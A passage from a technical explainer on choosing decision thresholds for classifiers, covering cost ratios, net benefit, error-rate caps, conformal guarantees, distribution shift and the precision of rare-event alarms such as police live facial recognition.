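Some engineers instead adjust the training data to reflect the costs and leave the threshold at 0.5. Under Elkan's formula, matching a threshold of 0.01 means multiplying the number of harmless examples by 1/99, either by giving each one less weight or by discarding nearly all of them. Elkan argues that this has little effect on Bayesian classifiers and decision trees, two common families of methods, and recommends training on the unaltered data and applying the costs afterwards.

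### The costs implied by common defaults

Any threshold t on calibrated scores is the right one if a miss is (1 − t) / t times as harmful as a false positive. An engineer who takes t from a software default or a standard measure is therefore also making an assumption about how harmful the two errors are relative to each other.

A threshold of 0.5 implies that the two errors are equally costly. scikit-learn hard-codes this value for two-class predictions, and its guide calls such rules "most certainly not ideal for most use cases". In the braking example, 0.5 would be right only if braking cost half as much as the collision. Flores and colleagues make the same calculation for prostate cancer, where measuring performance by accuracy amounts to treating erectile dysfunction from unnecessary treatment as half as bad as death.

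Choosing a threshold to maximise F1 implicitly sets the relative harm of the two errors. On calibrated scores, this threshold is half the best F1. A model whose best F1 is 0.9 therefore gets a threshold of 0.45, which implies that a miss is about 1.2 times as harmful as a false positive. For a model whose best F1 is 0.2, the threshold is 0.10 and the ratio is 9. The implied harm of a miss relative to a false positive thus increases as the model gets worse. The threshold can never exceed 0.5, so maximising F1 can't represent cases where a false positive is the worse error.

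Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, show that when the threshold is chosen to maximize F1, the decision on one case also depends on the other cases in the batch. A case with a probability of 0.1 is flagged if it is the highest in its batch, but not in a large batch where all the others have 0.5, since the threshold there is about 1/3. If a model cannot tell cases apart, flagging everything gives the best F1. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reviewed 32 measures, and F1 was the only one that failed both of their tests. It does not reliably reward correct probabilities, and it goes beyond purely statistical performance without properly accounting for costs.

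Youden's index, popular in medicine, is the detection rate minus the false positive rate. Lowering the threshold raises the index as long as the likelihood ratio at the threshold is above 1. When the ratio is 1, the score adds nothing to the base rate π, so the threshold that maximizes the index on calibrated scores is π. This implies that a miss is (1 − π) / π times as costly as a false positive. In *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, Smits (2010) gives the example of a test with the same detection and false positive rates in two populations. The index gives one miss the same weight as three false positives where 25% of people have the disease, and one false positive the same weight as three misses where 75% have it. Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist who considers a missed lung cancer worse in women than in men because fewer women have the disease.

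Youden's 1950 article stated that the index treats the two errors as equally undesirable, and *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* still describes it that way. But the index gives equal weight to the two error rates, which means equal weight for a single miss and a single false positive only when half of all cases are real events. By default, scikit-learn's tool for tuning thresholds maximises balanced accuracy, which is Youden's index on a different scale. A user who accepts this default when events are rare therefore gives a miss much more weight than a false positive.

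| Rule | Threshold on calibrated scores | Implied cost of a miss, in false positives |
|---|---:|---:|
| Default of 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Best F1 in the invented example (0.71) | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| Youden's index, base rate 10% | 0.10 | 9 |
| Youden's index, base rate 1% | 0.01 | 99 |

Smits objects to using the index by default, not to every use of it. A health service that screens for a rare disease may well want few misses if a positive result only sends people to a doctor, and in that setting the index appropriately gives a miss a higher cost than a false alarm.

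### Net benefit

An operator who can give only a rough cost ratio needs a way to compare thresholds over a range of ratios. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006 for medical tests, does this with a quantity called net benefit:

net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × p_t / (1 − p_t).

Here TP is the number of real events detected, FP the number of false positives, n the number of cases, and p_t the lowest probability at which the decision-maker would act. The last factor is the cost ratio C_FP / C_FN, so the formula converts false positives into an equivalent number of detections and subtracts that number. For a given cost ratio, the option with the highest net benefit also has the lowest expected cost.

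Vickers and colleagues use a hypothetical test for aggressive prostate cancer that detects 40% of cancers and has a false positive rate of 10%, in men of whom 10% have the disease. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer has a p_t of 10%. The net benefit of the test is then 0.04 − 0.09 / 9 = 0.03, equivalent to finding three cancers per 100 men without any unnecessary biopsies. Biopsying every man has a net benefit of zero at this p_t. For a doctor with a p_t of 5%, however, biopsying every man has a net benefit of 0.053, compared with 0.035 for the test.

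The same calculation shows which threshold to choose in the invented example, where the ROC curve did not. The table gives each threshold's net benefit per 1,000 cases, measured in detected events.

| Cost of a miss, in false positives | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 | Act on every case |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 41 | 35 | −85 | −800 |
| 4 | 48 | 69 | 50 | −125 |
| 9 | 49 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
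| 19 | 50 | 78 | 86 | 53 |
| 99 | 50 | 80 | 93 | 91 |

Of these options, a threshold of 0.8 is best if a miss is less than 1.2 times as bad as a false positive, 0.5 is best if it is 1.2 to 9 times as bad, and 0.2 is best if it is 9 to 144 times as bad. Above 144, the system should act on every case and needs no model. An operator who is sure only that a miss is between two and eight times as bad as a false positive can therefore choose 0.5 without settling on an exact figure.

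### Whether harms have a common price

Deriving a threshold this way requires putting the two harms on one scale, and many people doubt that this is possible. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, writes that some consequences of a wrong diagnosis, such as anxiety and pain, "resist precise cost quantification". *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning during breast irradiation* states that in most applications the gains and losses are unknown and impossible to measure.

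The difficulty is worse in safety systems outside medicine. Setting a threshold for an emergency brake means weighing deaths against delays and whiplash, and setting one for a police face search means weighing a missed suspect against a wrongful stop. The person the police stop is usually not the person they protect, and never agreed to how the two errors are weighed.

Supporters of this approach reply that the choice is unavoidable. Vickers and colleagues argue that nobody can use a model to make decisions if nobody can say whether a 40% risk is high or low. A decision-maker only needs to know how bad one error is relative to the other, and their choices reveal that ratio. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. This threshold implies that he treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary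 biopsy, even if he has never made that comparison.

That reply works better for a patient deciding about his own body than for an authority deciding about other people. Even experts' ratios vary widely. Van Calster and colleagues report that, in discussions about what risk of malignancy would justify advanced surgery on an ovarian tumour, clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold means accepting 19 unnecessary operations for each justified one, and a 40% threshold means accepting 1.5.

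### Capping one error

The Neyman-Pearson approach, which comes from the theory of hypothesis tests, sets a maximum for one error rate and minimizes the other, so the operator doesn't have to assign costs to the errors. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) describes a version in which the operator considers only classifiers with a miss rate of at most α and picks the one with the lowest false positive rate. The Neyman-Pearson lemma shows that the best rule again compares the likelihood ratio with a fixed number, but here α determines that number instead of the costs.

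With a 5% cap on the miss rate, the operator of the hypothetical system has to set the threshold at 0.2 and accept 180 false alarms per 1,000 cases. Capping the false positive rate at 5% instead leads to a threshold of 0.5 and 20 misses per 1,000 cases.

*Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (2022) argues that practitioners can find a maximum error rate easier to interpret and choose than a cost. A regulator can write a maximum rate into a rule, and an operator can set it without knowing the base rate. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) adds that weighting errors by cost does not explicitly control either error rate. However, a classifier that meets the maximum on its training data can still exceed it on new data. In Huang's simulations, classifiers tuned to detect exactly 95% of the priority class in their training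 data detected less than 95% of it, on average, in new data.

Critics of caps reply that a cap still implies a relative cost for the two errors but leaves it unstated. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of requiring at least 90% sensitivity so that a test finds at least 90% of cancers. Depending on the prevalence and the false positive rate, this rule can require very different risk thresholds, and they conclude that it has no basis in decision theory. Mathematical results support the critics' argument. The proof in *Causal Link Discovery with Unequal Edge Error Tolerance* (2025) handles a cap on one error by minimising a weighted sum of both, and the weight acts as a relative cost. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) solves capped problems by turning them into problems with costs.

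In the invented example, the 5% cap on misses selects a threshold of 0.2, which minimizes the total harm from errors only if a miss is between 9 and 144 times as bad as a false positive. If the base rate falls from 10% to 1% and both error rates stay the same at every threshold, the cap still selects 0.2. But lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 now adds 99 false positives for each extra event caught, up from 9. A threshold of 0.2 therefore minimizes harm only if a miss is between 99 and 1,584 times as bad as a false positive, although nobody has decided that misses are worse than before.

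The critics are right that a cap on one error rate commits its users to a trade between the two errors. The calculation yields a range that describes what the decision gives up, but it does not show that the two harms have a true relative weight hidden by the cap. The range is worth knowing before anyone approves a cap. An authority that limits misses to 5% can work out how many wrongful stops it accepts to find one more suspect, then defend that number in public or change the limit.

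### Choosing when the costs are uncertain

If the operator can assign probabilities to the possible costs, the formula still works with the average costs. For example, if a false positive costs 1 unit and a miss is equally likely to cost 9 or 189 units, whatever the score, then the average cost of a miss is 99 units and the threshold is 0.01. Averaging the separate thresholds for the two miss costs, 0.10 and 0.005, would wrongly give about 0.05, because it gives too little weight to the 189-unit miss.

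A wrong estimate of the error costs can lead to a wrong decision even when the model is perfectly calibrated. *Setting decision thresholds when operating conditions are uncertain* (Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Flach, 2019) gives the example of a spam filter that assumes a cost of 28 cents for blocking a good message and 4 cents for letting spam through. Its threshold is 0.875, so it delivers a message with a spam probability of 0.8. If the user's true costs are 21 and 7 cents, the threshold should have been 0.75 and the filter should have blocked the message.

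The method that works best when the assumed costs are correct may do worse than another when they are wrong. Ferri and colleagues trained a decision tree on a collection of emails and compared two ways of setting its threshold. The assumed cost ratio called for a threshold of 0.15. Using that value directly gave an expected loss of about 0.1, compared with about 0.2 for a threshold tuned on the training data. When the true costs called for 0.4 instead, the loss from the direct method rose above 0.3, while the loss from the tuned threshold fell slightly. They tested on only 1% of the emails, so the example shows that such a reversal can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

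When the operator knows only a range for the cost ratio, it makes sense to judge a model over that range alone. The Brier score, the average squared difference between score and outcome, equals the expected cost averaged over every cost ratio, assuming that the user always sets the threshold by the formula. *Cost Curves* (2006) quotes an earlier warning that such an average is worthless if two models' curves cross and the true ratio is known to lie on one side of the crossing. Flores and colleagues therefore propose a version of the Brier score that averages only over thresholds that experts consider plausible, such as 5% to 20%.

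Sometimes the best threshold changes within the plausible range of cost ratios. Suppose the operator of the invented system uses the surgeons' range, in which a miss costs between 1.5 and 19 times as much as a false positive. A threshold of 0.5 is best in the lower part of that range and 0.2 is best in the upper part. One cautious policy is to choose the threshold with the smaller worst-case loss relative to the best threshold, but to apply it the operator must know which of the two costs is uncertain, as well as the range of their ratio. If a false positive costs 1 unit and the cost of a miss is uncertain, choosing 0.5 can add up to 150 units to the loss per 1,000 cases and choosing 0.2 can add up to 112.5, so the policy favours 0.2. If a miss costs 1 unit and the cost of a false positive is uncertain, the figures are 7.9 for 0.5 and 75 for 0.2, so the policy favours 0.5.

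## Testing a threshold on data, and what can be guaranteed

An operator who caps the false positive rate at 5% wants the cap to hold across all future harmless cases, but can only estimate that rate from a sample of harmless cases. The likely error depends on the sample's size, whether the operator also used the sample to choose the threshold, and whether future cases resemble it.

### Setting the threshold at a quantile

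The common procedure needs only harmless cases. An engineer collects some that were not used in training, runs the model on them and sorts their scores. With 1,000 cases and a target false-positive rate of 5%, the engineer sets the threshold just above the 950th lowest score, so that 50 cases trigger the action. Only the order of the scores matters, so the procedure works for raw similarities as well as for probabilities. Researchers usually call the held-out cases a calibration set, although the procedure does not change how well calibrated the scores are.

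If a threshold only just meets a false positive limit on sample data, its actual false positive rate has roughly an even chance of exceeding that limit. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each, about half of them harmless. In each data set, they picked the lowest threshold at which no more than 5% of the harmless cases triggered the action. Only about half of these thresholds had an actual false positive rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the measured rate over several parts of the data, did no better.

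Their remedy is to put the threshold just above the k-th lowest score, with k somewhat larger than the target suggests. Let q be the score that exactly 5% of all harmless cases exceed. The true false positive rate is above 5% only if the threshold lies below q, and for that to happen at least k of the n held-out scores must lie below q. Each score does so with a probability of 95%. For a general limit α, the chance of breaking the limit is therefore at most

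v(k) = Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. The engineer takes the smallest k for which v(k) is no greater than δ, the accepted chance of breaking the limit. With α and δ both at 5%, the formula gives these values:

| Held-out harmless cases | Most that may trigger the action | Share |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 59 | 0 | 0% |
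| 100 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 463 | 4.6% |

With fewer than 59 cases, no threshold qualifies. A small sample also reduces detections, because the threshold must be set higher than the limit itself requires. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to data arranged in multi-dimensional arrays, with a default of 10% for both α and δ. At those settings, 22 cases are enough.

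### Choosing and judging on the same cases

A threshold chosen because it did best on a test set will usually do worse on new cases. Suppose two systems both detect 80% of real events, and an engineer tests each on 100 events of its own. Chance moves each result by about 4 percentage points, and the better of the two averages about 82%, so reporting the better result overstates the detection rate by about 2 points on average. The effect is smaller for neighbouring thresholds tested on the same data, because chance affects their results similarly, but it grows with the number of thresholds compared, and an engineer may compare dozens.

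*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measures the effect for a questionnaire whose total score is used to screen for depression. In simulated studies of 100 participants, the cutoff that looked best in each study overstated the detection rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points, compared with the rate for a cutoff of 8 in the full database. The overstatement fell to 4.9 points with 200 participants, 2.2 with 500 and 1.8 with 1,000. The share of healthy people correctly cleared stayed within about one point of the full-database figure at every sample size. The detection rate was probably overstated more because it is calculated only from participants with depression, who are usually far outnumbered by healthy people in a screening sample.

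To avoid biased error rates, engineers usually use separate sets of cases to train the model, choose the threshold and measure its error rates. If they adjust the threshold after disappointing results on the last set, they have used that set to choose the threshold and need new cases for an unbiased estimate.

### How many cases a rare error needs

If the true false positive rate is p, the chance that n independent harmless cases produce no false positive is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. Drug-safety specialists call this approximation the rule of three and use it when a side effect does not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that seeing no events does not show that a treatment is harmless.

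To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 harmless cases with no false positives. One false positive raises the requirement to about 47,000 cases, and two raise it to about 63,000. A system that only just meets the limit will probably fail the 30,000-case test. Even a system with a true rate of 1 in 20,000 has only a 22% chance of passing. To pass nine times in ten, a system needs a true rate of about 1 in 300,000.

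The cases also have to be independent. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes, but most of them are nearly identical, so they may be little more informative about other roads than a few dozen separate scenes. Label errors can also inflate the false positive count. If one in 1,000 of the supposedly harmless cases is a real event, a sample of 30,000 contains about 30 real events, and a good detector will flag most of them. Each of those counts as a false positive until somebody checks the label.

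*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule of three also applies to subgroups. If 300 of the 30,000 cases come from one hospital or one language, and none of them is a false positive, the upper bound on the false positive rate for that subgroup is still 1%.

Guaranteeing a limit on the miss rate requires data on real events, which are often much harder to collect than non-events. Tong and colleagues used data on the start of mass killings by states, with 60 events among 6,365 observations. Their method sets aside half of the events for choosing the threshold. Even if a system detected all 30, this would not show with 95% confidence that its miss rate was below about 9.5%.

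### Conformal risk control

The quantile rule covers errors that either happen or do not, but some errors come in degrees, such as the share of a tumour that a model fails to mark on a scan. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for any loss that has a known maximum and never increases as the system becomes more cautious. The method extends conformal prediction, a family of methods that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s.

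For a limit on misses, being more cautious means lowering the threshold. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose the limit α and note the largest possible loss B, which is 1 if a miss counts as 1 and a detection as 0.
2. For each threshold τ, calculate R(τ), the average loss on n held-out real events.
3. Add one imaginary event with the worst possible loss to that average.
4. Use the highest threshold at which the new average is still within the limit.

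In symbols, the threshold is the highest τ for which

[n / (n + 1)] × R(τ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Suppose there are 19 held-out events, the limit is 10%, and the lowest three scores are 0.12, 0.31 and 0.38. A threshold of 0.31 misses one event, and adding the imaginary miss gives 2/20, or 10%. A threshold of 0.38 misses two events and gives 3/20, or 15%. The method therefore sets the threshold at 0.31.

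This works because, if the next real event and the 19 old ones come from the same source and their order carries no information, the next event is equally likely to have the lowest of the 20 scores, the second lowest, and so on. The system misses it only if its score is one of the lowest two, which has a probability of 2/20. For losses that come in degrees, the imaginary event stands in for the next real one, and the method assigns it the worst possible loss because the real loss is unknown.

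The 10% is an average over both the next event and the draw of the 19 held-out events. An operator draws only one sample, and with 19 events there is a 42% chance that the chosen threshold has a true miss rate above 10% and an 8% chance that the rate is above 20%. More data narrows the spread of true miss rates. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of growths in the gut, with a 10% limit on the average share of each growth that the model missed. They used 1,000 images to set the threshold and 781 to check it. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the missed share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results roughly followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits were above 10%.

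This method gives a weaker guarantee, so it needs fewer cases. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, it can set a threshold from 9,999 error-free cases, whereas the quantile rule with δ at 5% needs about 30,000. When no threshold meets the condition, the method uses the most cautious setting, which for a limit on misses means acting on every case.

The requirement that caution never increases the loss rules out some useful measures, such as precision. Raising a threshold never adds false positives, but it can lower precision if it removes proportionally more correct alarms than false ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for such measures the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever limit the operator has set. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends the theory to these cases and bounds how far the loss can exceed the limit.

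### Learn then Test

An operator who wants to compare many thresholds, or to require a minimum precision, can treat each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) starts from the assumption that every candidate breaks the limit, then calculates a p-value for each one. For a false positive limit, the p-value is the probability of seeing at most the observed number of false positives if the true rate were exactly at the limit. A small p-value is evidence that the candidate is within the limit.

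The more candidates there are, the greater the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the accepted chance of error δ by the number of candidates. The invented system from the start, with its 900 harmless cases and three candidate thresholds, gives these p-values:

| Threshold | False positives | p-value for a 5% limit | p-value for a 7% limit |
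|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8 | 9 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 0.54 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 180 | about 1 | about 1 |

With δ at 5% and three candidates, a threshold passes if its p-value is at most 0.017. Under a 5% limit, only the threshold of 0.8 passes. The threshold of 0.5 fails although its measured rate is exactly 5%, because a true rate slightly above the limit could easily produce the same count. Under a 7% limit, both 0.8 and 0.5 pass.

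The method guarantees, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, that every threshold that passes is within the limit. The operator can then use the same data to choose among them for any other reason, such as the highest detection rate. The method can also return no threshold.

Bonferroni's correction becomes too strict with hundreds of candidates. Angelopoulos and colleagues prefer to fix an order in advance, usually from the most cautious threshold to the least, test each candidate at the full δ, and stop at the first failure. This keeps the same guarantee and, in their experiments, allowed less cautious thresholds than Bonferroni's correction did.

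One of these experiments set two thresholds together for an image classifier. The first rejected pictures that did not resemble the training data, and was meant to wrongly reject at most 5% of ordinary pictures. The second was meant to ensure that the list of possible classes for an accepted picture left out the right one at most 1% of the time. The experiment used 8,000 held-out images and a δ of 10%, and the thresholds broke the limits in about 10% of the random splits, as the theory allows. The system also rejected more than 99% of 10,000 images from a different collection.

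### A worked example with a "not certified" result

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) applied this kind of testing to a common safety design, in which a system either accepts a model's answer or hands the case to a person. The model sorted small photographs into ten classes and was right on 92.92% of 10,000 test images. A second score estimated how likely each answer was to be wrong, and the system accepted answers whose score was low enough. The aim was an error rate of at most 5% among accepted answers.

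Gogulapati compared five such scores. One was the entropy of the model's class probabilities, which is high when the model spreads its probability over several classes. Another was the distance between an image's internal representation and the average for its predicted class. The procedure had four steps:

1. Before looking at any calibration label, fix 21 candidate thresholds for each score, using a separate set of 1,000 images.
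2. For each threshold, count the accepted answers and the errors among them in 250, 500 or 1,000 held-out images, and calculate an upper limit on the true error rate.
3. Correct for the 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, so that all the upper limits hold together with 95% confidence.
4. Among the thresholds that accept at least 20 images and have an upper limit within the target, choose the one that accepts the most.

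On 1,000 held-out images, the chosen entropy threshold accepted 846 answers, of which 15 (1.8%) were wrong. The upper limit on the error rate was 4.03%. On the test images, the same threshold accepted 84.82% of answers, and 2.05% of those were wrong. The large margin below 5% comes mostly from the correction for 315 combinations, and Gogulapati suggests that using fewer combinations or sequential testing could raise the share of accepted answers.

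With only 250 held-out images, entropy still qualified but accepted about 71% of answers. The distance score and a combination of it with two other scores were both "not certified", so the system accepted no answers with either. Gogulapati reported their error rate as undefined, because accepting no answers does not show an error rate of zero.

The correction explains much of this failure. To meet a 5% target, a single threshold fixed in advance needs at least 59 accepted answers with no errors. When 315 combinations are tested, each needs at least 171 out of the 250 images, again with no errors. "Not certified" therefore means that the evidence was too weak, and the true error rate may still be acceptable. With 1,000 held-out images, the distance score did qualify, and 1.65% of its accepted test answers were wrong.

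*ShiftGuard* does not test its procedure on shifted data. All the images came from one collection, and Gogulapati trained only one model on them. The results therefore show only how the procedure behaves when its assumptions hold.

### Single cases and subgroups

A certified false positive rate of 5% describes harmless cases as a group, not the chance that each one will trigger the action. A model usually gives the same input the same score every time, so most harmless messages will never trigger a violence filter, while a particular news report about a massacre may trigger it whenever somebody posts it.

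Subgroups can differ just as much. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which studies the requests that language models send to other software, shows that a group making up a share g of the cases can have an error rate as high as α/g without breaking the overall limit α. With a 5% limit, a group that makes up 10% of cases could have an error rate of 50% if the other cases had no errors. The proposed remedy is a separate limit and threshold for each group, which requires enough held-out cases from each.

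### Thresholds on new data

All these guarantees assume that future cases come from the same source as the held-out ones. Weng and colleagues, who showed how much the wording of a safety prompt changes a score, also tested whether a false positive limit holds when the source changes. They set thresholds for the same seven image-and-text models so that at most 5% of the safe inputs in one benchmark's training data were flagged. They then applied these thresholds unchanged to that benchmark's test data and to a second benchmark.

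The average false positive rate for the three scoring methods was between 5.4% and 6.0% on the first benchmark's test data, and between 16.2% and 17.4% on the second benchmark. Calibrating the scores on the first benchmark did not help. Weng and colleagues measured rates of 17.4% and 19.5% for the two calibrated versions.

Sampling error could explain much of the small excess on the first benchmark. Its test data contain about 1,260 safe inputs, so if the true rate were 5%, the measured rate would often fall between 4.4% and 5.6%. Sampling error in the training data cannot explain the second result. With about 4,800 safe training inputs, the correction by Tong and colleagues would have lowered the permitted share from 5% to about 4.5%, far too little to prevent a rate of 17%.

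*Beyond Aggregate Risk* shows that when conditions change, a threshold's average loss can grow by at most the total variation distance between the old and new cases, provided each loss lies between 0 and 1. This distance is the largest amount by which the probability of any one event differs between the old and new cases. If the error rate was at most 5% on the old cases and the distance is 0.10, the error rate on the new cases is at most 15%. The bound is hard to use because nobody can calculate the distance without knowing what the new cases look like.

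When the mix of cases changes in a known way, reweighting the held-out cases to match it can repair the threshold, but the system may then act on fewer cases. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested a system that answers users' requests only when it is confident enough. When requests outside its scope rose to 30% of the traffic, the precision of the old rule fell to 0.753. Exact reweighting raised it to 0.935, but the system then handled only 45.5% of requests. Reweighting the inputs cannot help if they look the same as before and only the right answers have changed. After a mild change of that kind, recalibrating with new labels restored precision to 0.913 but roughly halved the share of requests handled. After a stronger one, the recalibrated system answered no requests.

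Some thresholds do stay within their limits on new data. *CARE* (2026) used Learn then Test to limit omissions in medical summaries to 15%, then applied each threshold to other data sets. The omission rate stayed within the limit in 19 of 20 transfers and reached 15.5% in the other. The rates had started well below 15%, and this margin absorbed much of the change. A system can also gain a margin by answering very few cases. In tests on changed data in *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), one version of the system never exceeded a 5% error limit in 27 tests, but it answered only 1.4% of cases on average. With a 10% limit, it answered 60.1% and exceeded the limit in 6 of the 27 tests.

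The more reliable remedy is a new sample from the place where the system runs. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) argues for this in electricity grids, where operators check whether the loss of any one component would overload the others. A fast model can pick out cases that seem safe enough to skip the full calculation. But the grid's controller changes the conditions the model works under, so past records may not match current cases. The proposed method runs the full calculation on a new sample of current cases and sets the threshold from those results, so it does not have to model the change.

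### What a false positive limit leaves out

None of the false positive limits above restricts misses. A threshold higher than any score the model produces has a false positive rate of zero but misses every real event. In Weng and colleagues' results on the first benchmark, false positives stayed close to the 5% target, but the three ways of scoring detected only 17.2% to 30.7% of unsafe inputs on average, so each missed more than two-thirds of them.

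Limiting both errors requires held-out real events as well as harmless cases. Learn then Test can then check both limits together, and a threshold passes only if the larger of its two p-values is small enough. Suppose the invented system's operator allows 7% false positives and 10% misses. The thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5 pass the false positive limit but miss 50 and 20 of the 100 real events. The threshold of 0.2 misses only 5 but has a false positive rate of 20%. None of the three qualifies, and more test data would not change that unless the measured rates were badly wrong. The operator has to relax a limit, look for a better threshold between these three, or get a better model.

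## Rare events: why many alarms are false, and how people respond

A threshold can meet a tested limit on false positives and still produce mostly false alarms. The limit ensures only that a small share of harmless cases trigger an alarm. A nurse or police officer who receives an alarm needs to know the system's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, which falls as the event becomes rarer.

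### From error rates to precision

Let π be the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate. Of all cases, a share πD are real events that trigger the action and a share (1 − π)F are harmless cases that trigger it, so

precision = πD / [πD + (1 − π)F].

Suppose an event occurs in 1 of 10,000 inputs, and a system detects 99% of events with a false positive rate of 0.1%. A million inputs contain 100 events and 999,900 harmless cases. The system detects 99 events and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so its precision is 99 / 1,099, or about 9%. The same two error rates give very different results at other base rates:

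| Base rate | Real alarms per million inputs | False alarms per million inputs | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 990 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

When events are rare, detecting more of them barely reduces the share of alarms that are false. In the worked case, catching all 100 events would raise precision only from 9.0% to 9.1%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to about 50%. As a rule of thumb, at least half the alarms are false unless the false positive rate is below the base rate.

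A precision of 9%, or about ten false alarms for each real one, may still be acceptable if a clerk can dismiss each false alarm in a few seconds. The same rate does far more harm if each alarm sends armed officers to a school.

### Live face recognition and its two denominators

Police use live face recognition to look for people on a watchlist, whereas they search stored police photographs to find possible names for an unknown face. In live use, software scores how closely each passing face matches those on the watchlist and alerts nearby officers when a score reaches the threshold.

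The Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the results of a trial that ran from 22 June to 31 October 2026. The system scanned 1,380,882 faces and raised 292 alerts, 9 of them wrong. The force reports an error rate of 0.00065%, which is the share of scans that led to a wrong alert, but 3.1% of the alerts were wrong. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article, discusses interim figures in which 8 wrong alerts were 0.0009% of more than 905,000 scans but 3.8% of 209 alerts.

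POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live facial recognition alerts in 2024–25 were correct. The ten false alerts were 0.5% of all alerts and 0.0003% of more than three million scans. One of Essex Police's 61 alerts was false, or 1.6%, which Biometric Update's *Essex police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025) reports as an accuracy of 99.9997%.

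The share of scans that produce false alerts measures how likely the system is to flag a passer-by wrongly. To judge how far to trust an alert, an officer needs the share of alerts that are false. The opinion article urges police to publish both figures. The case for doing so is strong, because the share of scans looks good simply when few passers-by are on the list. Assuming the London system found everyone on its list who walked past, a system that never raised an alert would have been right about more than 99.9% of the faces scanned there.

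Neither percentage includes wanted people who passed the camera without an alert. Police cannot count them in an ordinary deployment because nobody knows who they were. To estimate the miss rate, testers have to add volunteers to the watchlist and send them past the camera.

Two trials in London show how much the base rate matters. British Transport Police scanned more than half a million faces at railway stations in 18 deployments between February and July 2026 (Carter, 2026, *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial*). The trial cost £320,786 and produced one alert, which was false, and no arrests. In Croydon, the Metropolitan Police used fixed cameras to scan about 470,000 faces between October 2025 and March 2026. They also had one false alert, but they made 173 arrests (Biometric Update, *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR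 camera pilot*).

Both forces use NEC's NeoFace software, and both had roughly one false alert per half million faces. But the only alert at the stations was false, while in Croydon fewer than 1% of alerts were, if each arrest followed a separate alert. This is probably because few people on the railway force's list walked past. EC1 Echo's *Londoners wary of live facial recognition rollout* reports that the force said it deliberately looked only for serious offenders. However, a stricter threshold or worse camera positions could also have caused the system to miss people on the list, and one alert is far too few to estimate precision.

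In London, the share of false alerts fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to the news site South East Londoner. The counts alone do not show how much of the drop came from better software, a different threshold or a watchlist that matches more passers-by. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists each deployment up to 16 October, all with a threshold of 0.64. Its entries add up to about 2,880 alerts, of which 17 (0.6%) were confirmed as false. The force classes another 50 or so alerts as true but unconfirmed. If all of those were false, the share would be 2.3%.

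A correct match also does not always justify an arrest. The 2,077 London alerts led to 962 arrests. In Western Australia, police made 122 arrests, and many of the other alerts were for registered sex offenders whom officers stopped to speak to. Precision therefore depends on whether a "real event" means finding a person on the list or finding a person police have grounds to arrest.

Four of the ten people wrongly flagged in London were not stopped, and officers spoke to the other six for less than five minutes, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). None of the ten was arrested. Eight were black, and BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* quotes the force's view that the imbalance was not statistically significant in such a small sample. Whether it was significant depends on what proportion of the people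 scanned were black. Eight or more of the ten would be black by chance about 5% of the time if that proportion were half, but about 0.2% of the time if it were 30%.

### The Epic sepsis model

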